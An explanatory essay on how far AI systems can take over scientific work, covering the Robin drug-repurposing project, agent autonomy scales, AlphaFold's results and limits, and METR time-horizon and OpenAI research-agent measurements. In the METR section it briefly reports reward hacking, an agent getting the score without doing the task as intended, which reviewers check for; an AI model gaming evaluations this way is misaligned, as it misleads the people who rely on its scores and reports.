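# Can AI systems take over larger parts of scientific work? The reliability, integration and cost it would require, and who would have authority over the results

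## What would it mean for AI to take on more of a scientific workflow?

Automating science means using machines to do parts of research that scientists would otherwise do themselves. Much of this is uncontroversial. Statistical software and pipetting robots have saved researchers labour for decades. Two newer abilities have raised hopes of automating more. AlphaFold, a system from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures, and agents built on language models complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Whether these abilities together lead to AI doing larger parts of research depends on what those parts are and who makes which decisions in each.

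A scientific workflow is the series of stages from choosing a question to producing a result that other scientists accept. The stages in between are reading, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, analysing the data, reporting and checking. Authors divide the workflow differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six stages, including two for producing the manuscript but no separate one for checking it, although an unchecked manuscript is not yet a result that other scientists accept.

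### One project, stage by stage

One ordinary example is drug repurposing, in which researchers test whether a drug approved for one disease helps against another. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, used an AI system called Robin to look for a drug to repurpose for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. The project identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, as a candidate. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in enough detail to show who decided what.

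| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who decided it in the Robin project |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which disease deserves the time and money | People named the disease |
| Reading | Which papers matter, and which to believe | Robin, from 151 papers on the disease and about 400 on the chosen mechanism and existing treatments |
| Hypothesis | What goes wrong in the disease, and which drugs might correct it | Robin ranked ten mechanisms, then 30 drugs; people took the top five to the laboratory |
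| Design | What to measure, and in which cells | Robin picked the test; people changed one of its materials |
| Experiment | Whether a run went properly | People, who did all the laboratory work |
| Analysis | Which data to discard, and which statistics to apply | Robin, working from a prompt that people wrote |
| Report | What to claim, and how strongly | Robin made the data figures; the named authors are people |
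| Checking | Whether the result is right, and whether to go on | People analysed the data again themselves, and people decide when a candidate is good enough to stop |

Robin's top-ranked idea was that a drug might slow the disease by making a layer of cells behind the retina engulf more debris. To test this, the researchers gave the cells a drug and then tiny beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them. Robin's plan had called for fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they were available. Laboratories make small substitutions like this all the time, but this one meant the experiment measured how much the cells engulfed beads rather than cell fragments.

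At the analysis stage, Robin put the effect of ripasudil at 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, while a human analysis put it at 1.75 times. Both point the same way, but they differ more than fourfold in size, and somebody has to choose which number to use. So *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) claims more than the preprint supports when it describes the project's "intellectual framework" as "entirely AI-driven". The tone was more modest by the time the work appeared in *Nature*. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reports that the developers expect a scientist always to be in the loop, and that the treatment still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

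### Tools, agents and closed loops

A tool is used to answer one question. For example, a biologist gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted structure. The biologist still chooses which protein to study and decides what to do with the prediction.

An agent carries out a stage of the workflow. Most current research agents use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of its input. With further training, the continuation can be an answer, a plan or working code. By itself a model only outputs text. The software around it, the scaffold, supplies instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold runs the search or code specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) gives a formal definition in which an agent receives a goal *G* and a set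 of tools *T*, and follows a policy π, a rule for choosing the next action. It produces a finite sequence of actions, after which control returns to the scientist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within the stage. Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, meets this test. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question and then decides what to do with the reply is using a tool rather than an agent.

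A system can cover several stages by running several agents in sequence. The loop is closed if measured results also determine the next experiment without a person in between. Robin's loop was open. Its second list of drugs depended on the first round's results, but people chose what to test, ran the tests and uploaded the data. A self-driving laboratory closes the loop with automated equipment that chooses, runs and measures experiments in repeated rounds, within goals that people set.

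A closed loop can also rely on a poor signal. Among the systems that Ding and colleagues examined, nine arguably fed results back into the next step. Seven of these used an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's verdict. The developers of an eighth said it had a loop, but their released material did not document it. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform older than the language-model agents, used a physical measurement to select the next experiment.

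### From robot scientists to language-model agents

Closed-loop experimentation by robots came before language models. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King's team described in the 2009 paper *The Automation of Science*, generated hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robotics. It tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 enzymes. Its database listed those genes as unidentified, but the literature already held strong evidence for six of the answers. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from, and designed the basic format of its experiments. Its successor, Eve, worked on drug repurposing. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) used Eve to screen about 1,600 approved drugs against targets from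 parasites and other pathogens, and separately showed that it could learn from one batch of compounds which to test next. Their best-known finding, that the experimental cancer drug TNP-470 strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite, came from screening and retesting, without the learning loop. Both robots came from a line of work that recorded hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Adam's record linked more than 10,000 units of research, so a critic could trace a conclusion back to the experiments that supported it.

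From 2023 on, language models made the hand-built logical model unnecessary. Coscientist (2023) designed and ran chemical reactions using software and robotic equipment. The AI Scientist (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, went from idea to finished manuscript in machine learning. Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist followed in biomedicine. These systems are far more general than Adam, because they need only a new prompt for a new subject, while Adam needed a new formal model. They are also harder to check. A hypothesis may now be a paragraph of prose, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch can return different analyses from the same prompt and data, which is why Robin can run ten and combine them. Ding and colleagues examined a sample of 24 systems, drawn mainly from computing research and nearly all from 2023 or later. Developers had released code for 20 of them,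 but only nine had the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Tie and colleagues mapped more than 50 systems up to late 2025 and found that most did well at two or three stages of the workflow and were rudimentary at the others.

### Degrees of handover

Handover means letting an AI system make the decisions in a stage of research and carry them out without a person approving each step. It is a matter of degree because a stage contains several kinds of work. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on the distinction that the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. For example, a laboratory might let software collect and analyse every measurement but leave a biologist to decide how to act on them.

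Some developers let users set how much of the work the AI does without human review. The system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) proposes objectives, searches for candidates that meet them, and analyses how the search went. The same software runs in three modes. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists approve or revise both the objectives and the analysis. In "semi-pilot" mode, they review only the analysis, and in "autopilot" mode, they review nothing.

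Other designs set fixed points at which a person must make a decision. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for empirical social science in which people must choose the question, review whether the study design can support the conclusion, and decide whether to publish. They make the first two decisions before they can see the results, which makes it harder to adjust the question to suit the answer.

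Several surveys rate a system's autonomy with a single number, but these numbers are hard to compare across surveys. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places The AI Scientist at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people still hold the authority to verify and accept its results. Ding and colleagues place the same system at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, because its results feed back into its next step. Both ratings are fair, since they describe different things. When a second coder rated ten systems for Ding and colleagues, working from abstracts alone, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time. An older scheme, in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024), rates an agent separately on hypothesis, experiment and reasoning, then gives it the lowest of the three ratings, so that a strong stage at least doesn't obscure a weak one. A high level of autonomy also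 doesn't imply good work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own six-level scale, points out that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or wrong results.

How much of the work AI can sensibly take over also depends on the stage, because the verifier differs between stages. A verifier is whatever decides that a result is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a physical measurement or an expert. Code can be run against tests, but a new hypothesis has no such test when someone proposes it, so a judgement of how novel it looks has to be used instead. Ding and colleagues find that the checks are strongest around coding and execution, and weaker at the start and end of the workflow, where someone must decide what is worth studying and whether a finding is real.

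### The argument for handing over more

The case for giving AI larger parts of science rests on two developments. AI has automated a hard scientific step, predicting protein structures, and agents can carry out many steps of computer work in sequence. On this argument, scientists could hand over larger parts of research, provided that reliability, integration and cost improve and that someone has authority over the results.

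The argument's two premises are based on different systems. AlphaFold solves a hard problem but doesn't decide what to do next, while a coding agent makes many such decisions, often with tests to correct it. An agent that does hard science over many steps would have to combine these abilities, so the argument depends on its conditions being met.

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct on a defined kind of task, counting the failures it does not report. A system that can finish a long task also needs to be reliable before it can work without supervision. Researchers often measure agents by time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, commonly 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent that succeeds half the time can still help a scientist who checks everything it produces, but that success rate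 gives the scientist no reason to stop checking.

Integration means connecting AI systems to instruments, data, staff and approval procedures so that they can do routine work. This would help extend their role from computer work to science as a whole. Much of science happens in wet labs, which handle physical samples such as chemicals, cells or DNA. For this lab work, Robin produced only an outline, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that it does not yet produce protocols precise enough to carry out.

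Whether a laboratory would gain by handing over a stage of its work depends on cost. Williams and colleagues calculated this for Eve by taking the money saved by leaving compounds untested, then subtracting the value of any good compounds missed and the cost of the extra learning cycles. In one simulated search for a malaria drug, the best policy was to test between a third and a half of the library and then stop. The result would change if a person had to redo the machine's work afterwards, an expense Eve's designers did not have to include.

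Authority supports the last link, from an output to a result that others accept. It is the recognised power to decide what scientists investigate, what counts as established, who gets credit and who answers for errors. Better software does not give anyone this authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* gives the example of a critic, human or machine, that can identify a problem in a workflow but lacks the authority to stop the workflow.

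The argument depends on research dividing into stages that can be handed over, and some critics doubt that it does. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute objects that science is a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it. His objection seems weak against letting software analyse a file of cell measurements, but much stronger where people decide which diseases deserve study and when the evidence is good enough to try a drug on a patient.

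## What did protein-structure prediction automate, and why did it work?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which governs what the protein does in the cell. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap because DNA encodes it, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding the shape is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a laboratory has to produce and purify the protein, grow a crystal of it, and work out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that a single structure costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that biologists have experimental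 structures for fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

For half a century, researchers tried to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Mohnen and Gans describe two obstacles. A chain of only 100 amino acids can take more than 10^100 shapes, too many to try one by one. Even when researchers had a set of candidate shapes, no formula for judging physical plausibility was accurate enough to tell the correct one from the near misses. According to *Starting at Go*, a short history of the field, by around 2010 researchers had begun to turn from physics alone to statistical clues left by evolution.

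### How AlphaFold 2 gets from sequence to shape

Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because if one mutates, the other often has to mutate too for the protein to keep its shape. These linked changes are the main clue to the structure, so AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020 and released in 2021, starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly from other organisms. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If the structure of a related protein is already known, the system can use that too.

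*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that works on two tables: the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues (the amino acids in a chain). The network revises both through 48 successive blocks, using attention, an operation that computes how much weight each entry should get when the network updates another. Correlated changes in the alignment feed into the pair table, which in turn affects which parts of the alignment get more weight. The pair table also has to describe a shape that could exist in space. For any three residues i, j and k, the distances must satisfy d(i,j) ≤ d(i,k) + d(k,j), so the network updates the entry for i and j using the entries for i and k and for k and j.

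A structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place over several rounds. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. Jumper and colleagues found that the network reached the final shape of some proteins within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the structure through many more.

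AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own errors. Each residue gets a score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances around it will match those in an experimental structure. Biologists usually treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low. A separate estimate covers the relative positions of residues, including those far apart. Users need this second estimate to tell when a prediction has two parts of a protein right but arranges them incorrectly.

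### The blind test of 2020

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers structures they have solved but not released. Competitors receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one, find the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

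In that 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With all atoms counted, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, so they somewhat understate every method's error. The test also covered only 87 domains, the parts of a protein that fold as units, so Jumper and colleagues checked 3,144 more recent protein chains with no close relative in the training data. The median backbone error there was 1.46 ångströms, higher than in the competition but still much lower than the runner-up's 2.8.

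### Why it worked

DeepMind's network was new, but it depended on what the field had built up over decades: an archive of solved structures, a problem with a fixed input and output, an agreed measure of accuracy, and a regular blind competition. AlphaFold 2 added a usable estimate of its own error.

The archive, the Protein Data Bank, dates from the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish them in academic journals. By 2021 it covered around 100,000 distinct proteins. At $100,000 each, that is about $10 billion of laboratory work. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an essay from August 2026, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at current cloud prices.

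RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, gives a rough test of how much the archive mattered. As with proteins, the task is to predict a shape from a sequence, and CASP tests it blind with agreed scores. But proteins make up 95% of the archive's deposits, which leaves few examples of RNA. According to *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, which analyses the 2024 round, the best predictions got the overall shape right for a substantial fraction of single RNA molecules, but rarely for assemblies of several. This is what one would expect if the archive was essential, although RNA also differs from protein in other ways that could affect the results. Sequences without solved structures were also important. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and removing two of the large sequence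 databases lowered its score on the CASP14 proteins by 6.1 points of GDT.

Protein-structure prediction has a fixed input and output. Every protein has a sequence, and every entry in the archive is a list of atomic coordinates, so one network could train on all of them. Mohnen and Gans point out that two related questions, how a protein moves and how it binds to other molecules, can't be stated as cleanly as computational problems. A protein's shape can also depend on temperature, acidity and what is attached to it, none of which is in the sequence. AlphaFold 2's training leads it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, which may not be the one a biologist needs.

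The agreed measure and the competition made it hard for developers to fool others or themselves about how well their methods worked. They didn't produce the breakthrough on their own, since CASP ran for more than two decades with slow progress. Before CASP, developers typically tested their methods on structures that were already public, and *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this risks biasing predictions towards the known answer even when the developers are careful. CASP needs a steady supply of unpublished experimental results to avoid this. For the 2024 round, *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* counts 103 structures from 56 experimental groups in 15 countries. CASP also needs money, and Greener (2025) writes that it has struggled for funding and got a reprieve from Google, whose own AI laboratory makes the best-known system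 in the competition.

The error estimate helped in both training and use. DeepMind had an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the final version on a mixture of these and real structures. The estimate also helps users decide which parts of a prediction to rely on. Across 10,795 chains, the confidence score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

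Few other scientific tasks meet all of these conditions. Weather forecasting comes close, since decades of measurements exist and each new day provides a blind test. Predicting how a drug binds to a protein meets some of them. CASP now runs blind tests of these predictions, and ChEMBL, a public database, holds over 24 million measurements of how compounds act on their targets, but drug companies leave much of their data unpublished. Working out what a protein does in a disease is further from meeting the conditions, because the answer may be a mechanism, a pathway or a set of conditions, and researchers have no common way to score it. There is no archive of correct answers for choosing which disease to study.

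### What it left to the laboratory

DeepMind and its partners have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so people still choose which proteins to study but not which ones to predict. Mohnen and Gans write that this choice usually starts from a specific question, such as a disease mechanism or a possible drug target, and then depends on whether the protein is practical to work with.

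A prediction also needs confirming when the details matter. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 electron-density maps, the experimental data from which crystallographers build their models. They made these maps without using the published structures, so the comparison did not favour those structures. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures.

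| AlphaFold's confidence in the residue | Median distance | Share more than 2 ångströms away |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: the same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score clearly works, since errors grow as it falls. But one in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was misplaced by enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit there. Some of this is ordinary variation, because the same protein in two different crystals also differs by that much at 5% of residues. Errors also occurred where they would do harm. Of the 733 residues that the publications on these structures discussed by name, 7% had a predicted side chain (the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the backbone) that was incompatible with the data, the same rate as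 for residues in general. The sample was also fairly easy, since 86% of its residues had scores above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

Terwilliger and colleagues still call the predictions exceptionally useful hypotheses. Hill and Stein describe one case, from the laboratory of the biologist Andrea Pauli. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose part in reproduction nobody had known. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. They then had to do further experiments to show that it does.

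Prediction has improved since 2020, but unevenly. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, an independent assessment of the 2024 competition, predicting the fold of a single domain is "nearly solved", and the competitors missed no fold in the test. This is a narrower claim than the one Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) make in *AlphaFold*, that AlphaFold 2 "solved the protein structure prediction problem". The competitors still had trouble with incomplete sequences, irregular stretches of the chain, and proteins that change shape when they bind to a partner. Proteins that can switch between folds also remain difficult. In a review, Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that AlphaFold-based methods often predict the alternative fold inaccurately, with low confidence, or not at all.

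The organisers of CASP report an enormous gain in 2022 on complexes of several proteins, followed by signs of a "performance plateau" in some key areas in 2024. The next round closed to predictions in August 2026, and its conference is in December. Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 also predict how small molecules sit in a protein. Optibrium, which sells drug-design software and so is not a neutral source, warns in Drug Discovery World (2026) that these systems' performance can decline on targets unlike those in the training data. That weakness would be serious, because new drug targets are often unlike the old ones.

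### Did structural biologists do more, or less?

AlphaFold does not appear to have replaced laboratory experiments. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found no sign that laboratories were running fewer experiments. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, because near the end of the period over 60% of deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release.

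AlphaFold changed how crystallographers did their work. They can interpret their data much more easily if they start from a similar structure, a technique known as molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, someone had to have solved a similar protein already. By early 2024, among researchers who used the technique on a protein with no similar experimental structure and named their starting model, more than half named an AlphaFold prediction. So predictions became an input to the experiments they might have replaced. Hill and Stein note that the steady output of experimental structures may also reflect specialists, many of them tenured, continuing to do the experiments they trained for whether or not anyone still needs them. But top journals have kept publishing these structures at a similar rate, which suggests that other scientists still value them.

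Other studies find increases, but they make different comparisons. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. These are associations, and the keenest adopters may have been unusually productive anyway. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold 2 successfully. Yu avoided this problem by comparing the whole field with other life sciences. The number of publications did not change, but citations to new projects rose by 10%.

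Mohnen and Gans compared proteins rather than people. They estimate that, for a protein that AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently along its whole length, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Laboratories may have moved effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, which would partly reconcile these results with Hill and Stein's flat total. But that move should have raised the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories solve, and Hill and Stein found that the score fell by about a point, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

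It is also unclear whether AlphaFold has led research into new areas. Mohnen and Gans find fewer structures with novel folds, and worry that this will leave later AI systems with narrower training data. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 structures and conclude that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. The decline could have stopped across the field even if growth was weaker among the proteins that AlphaFold predicts best, but the two teams interpret much the same archive in opposite ways. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) offers an intermediate interpretation, in which AlphaFold mostly revived research on nearly dormant topics and added relatively few new concepts.

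### From one step to a workflow

The effects are harder to find in the later steps from structure to treatment. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research on the proteins without a prior structure, into areas such as function and disease, rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, with the increase reaching 35% to 40% by 2024. But they found no matching rise in tests of whether potential drugs bind to these proteins, one of the first steps in drug discovery. They may have missed a real increase, because their estimate is noisy and excludes work that companies keep private. They tentatively suggest that a structure isn't enough to start on a drug, because researchers must first establish what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes slow work with cells and animals.

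There is even less evidence of benefit to patients. Drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years, and Hill and Stein thought it was too early to expect drugs that originated with AlphaFold even to be in clinical trials. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2, and that patents also cite such research more often. These citations show that someone found the work relevant, but they don't measure whether a drug helped patients.

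AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that an AI system can do one step of research that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and do it for millions of cases at little cost. Other steps with a comparable archive of data, a fixed question and a reliable test are good candidates for automation. AlphaFold is much weaker evidence that AI can take over a whole workflow, because the steps before and after the prediction lack the features that made the prediction possible. Even for the step it automated, scientists still ran experiments and used the predictions to speed them up.

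A supporter of broader automation could reply that language-model agents don't need a separate archive for each task, since they are already trained on general text and code. If so, the conditions AlphaFold needed would not limit them in the same way. Evidence on this has to come from the agents themselves, because AlphaFold is a tool rather than an agent.

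## What do long software tasks tell us about research?

A research agent has to carry out many steps in a row. The best-known evidence that agents can do this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures agents' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take human experts. These have grown from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. But nearly all the tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can mark, whereas a research project often starts from a vague question and has no marking scheme. Evidence on whether the ability carries over to research comes mainly from AI companies' records of their own research and from one direct test on unpublished research questions.

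### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on tasks from a suite of over a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

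METR then connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite. Software scores the runs. Human reviewers check runs that may involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores where necessary.

Agents usually complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two. One way to write it is:

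p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p(t) is 0.5), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p(t) is 0.8, equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β equal to 1, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

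A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On METR's first suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A scientist who knew which tasks were in the first group could give them to the agent with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't help to identify them.

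### From minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. The first four values below come from that release, and the last two come from later measurements that the AI company Anthropic cites in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
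| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These values are imprecise. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour when METR changed its tasks and testing software. METR reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for 2025 models may be somewhat high.

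Estimates of how fast horizons are growing depend on the starting date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In the January 2026 data, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic gives a similar figure. Going from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of full-time work, would take about ten months at the fastest of these rates and almost two years at the slowest.

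METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long. Tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some longer ones that it mostly fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed relationship between task length and success. METR published another estimate in June 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider it robust.

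Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like those in the suite. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, which makes them fair to people and agents new to the project. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project could be much quicker. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when the whole work is graded instead of only what an algorithm can check. It found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, but the horizons themselves were different. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

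### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies use agents to help develop their next models, so they have records of how agents perform on real research tasks. AI research should be a favourable case for automation, because it is largely computer work and resembles METR's tasks more closely than biology or chemistry does.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

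A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention as successes. It estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. From August to mid-October, success rates varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from the report with others from two press accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

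| Kind of work | Estimated success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Coding's place at the bottom is surprising, since METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks. This may be because the code here has to work inside a large existing system with unwritten requirements, while METR's tasks are self-contained. So a high score on software tasks doesn't guarantee success even on the software parts of research.

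These figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own agents on its own work. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the November comparison used an updated method, and that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate more suitable tasks, but it would understate any improvement if they began delegating harder ones. TechRadar adds that tasks that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

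In October, agents completed slightly under half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks without help, while METR had estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for a rival's model tested seven months earlier. Differences between the two measures would explain some of this gap. OpenAI counts any task that needed intervention as a failure, and a task that takes one of its researchers three hours might take METR's contractors much longer because they lack the background. But the gap is at least fourfold, and METR's own warnings would suggest a gap in this direction. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't imply that an agent can do two days of a researcher's work.

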